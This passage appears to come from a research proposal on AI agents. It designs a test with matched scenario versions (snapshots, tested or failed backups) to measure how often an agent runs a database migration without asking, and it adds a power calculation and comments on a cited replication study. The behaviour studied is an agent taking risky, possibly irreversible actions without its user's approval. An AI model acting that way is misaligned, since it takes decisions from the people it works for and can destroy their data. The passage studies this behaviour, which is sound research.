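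| B | Nothing, but the harness saves the repository before each step | Ask as often as in A |
| C | A tested database backup that the agent can't delete | Ask less often |
| D | A database backup whose last test restore failed | Check the backup, then ask as often as in A |

The main measure would be the share of attempts in which the agent runs the migration without asking. If the copy trained on git skips the question more often than the other copy even in version A, the training has made it bolder in general. If the gap appears only in version B, the trained copy is relying on a snapshot that doesn't contain the phone numbers. If the trained copy skips the question less often in both versions, the training has made it more careful. The researchers would need to repeat the test with cloud servers, messages and other external effects to check that the result isn't specific to databases.

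The test would also need about 690 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* has the right structure, with matched versions of each accident, but far fewer sessions. Excluding the accident with the placeholders, each of its two agents ran 27 sessions across nine recreated accidents and did no harm. That result is encouraging, but it is still compatible with a true harm rate of about 10%.
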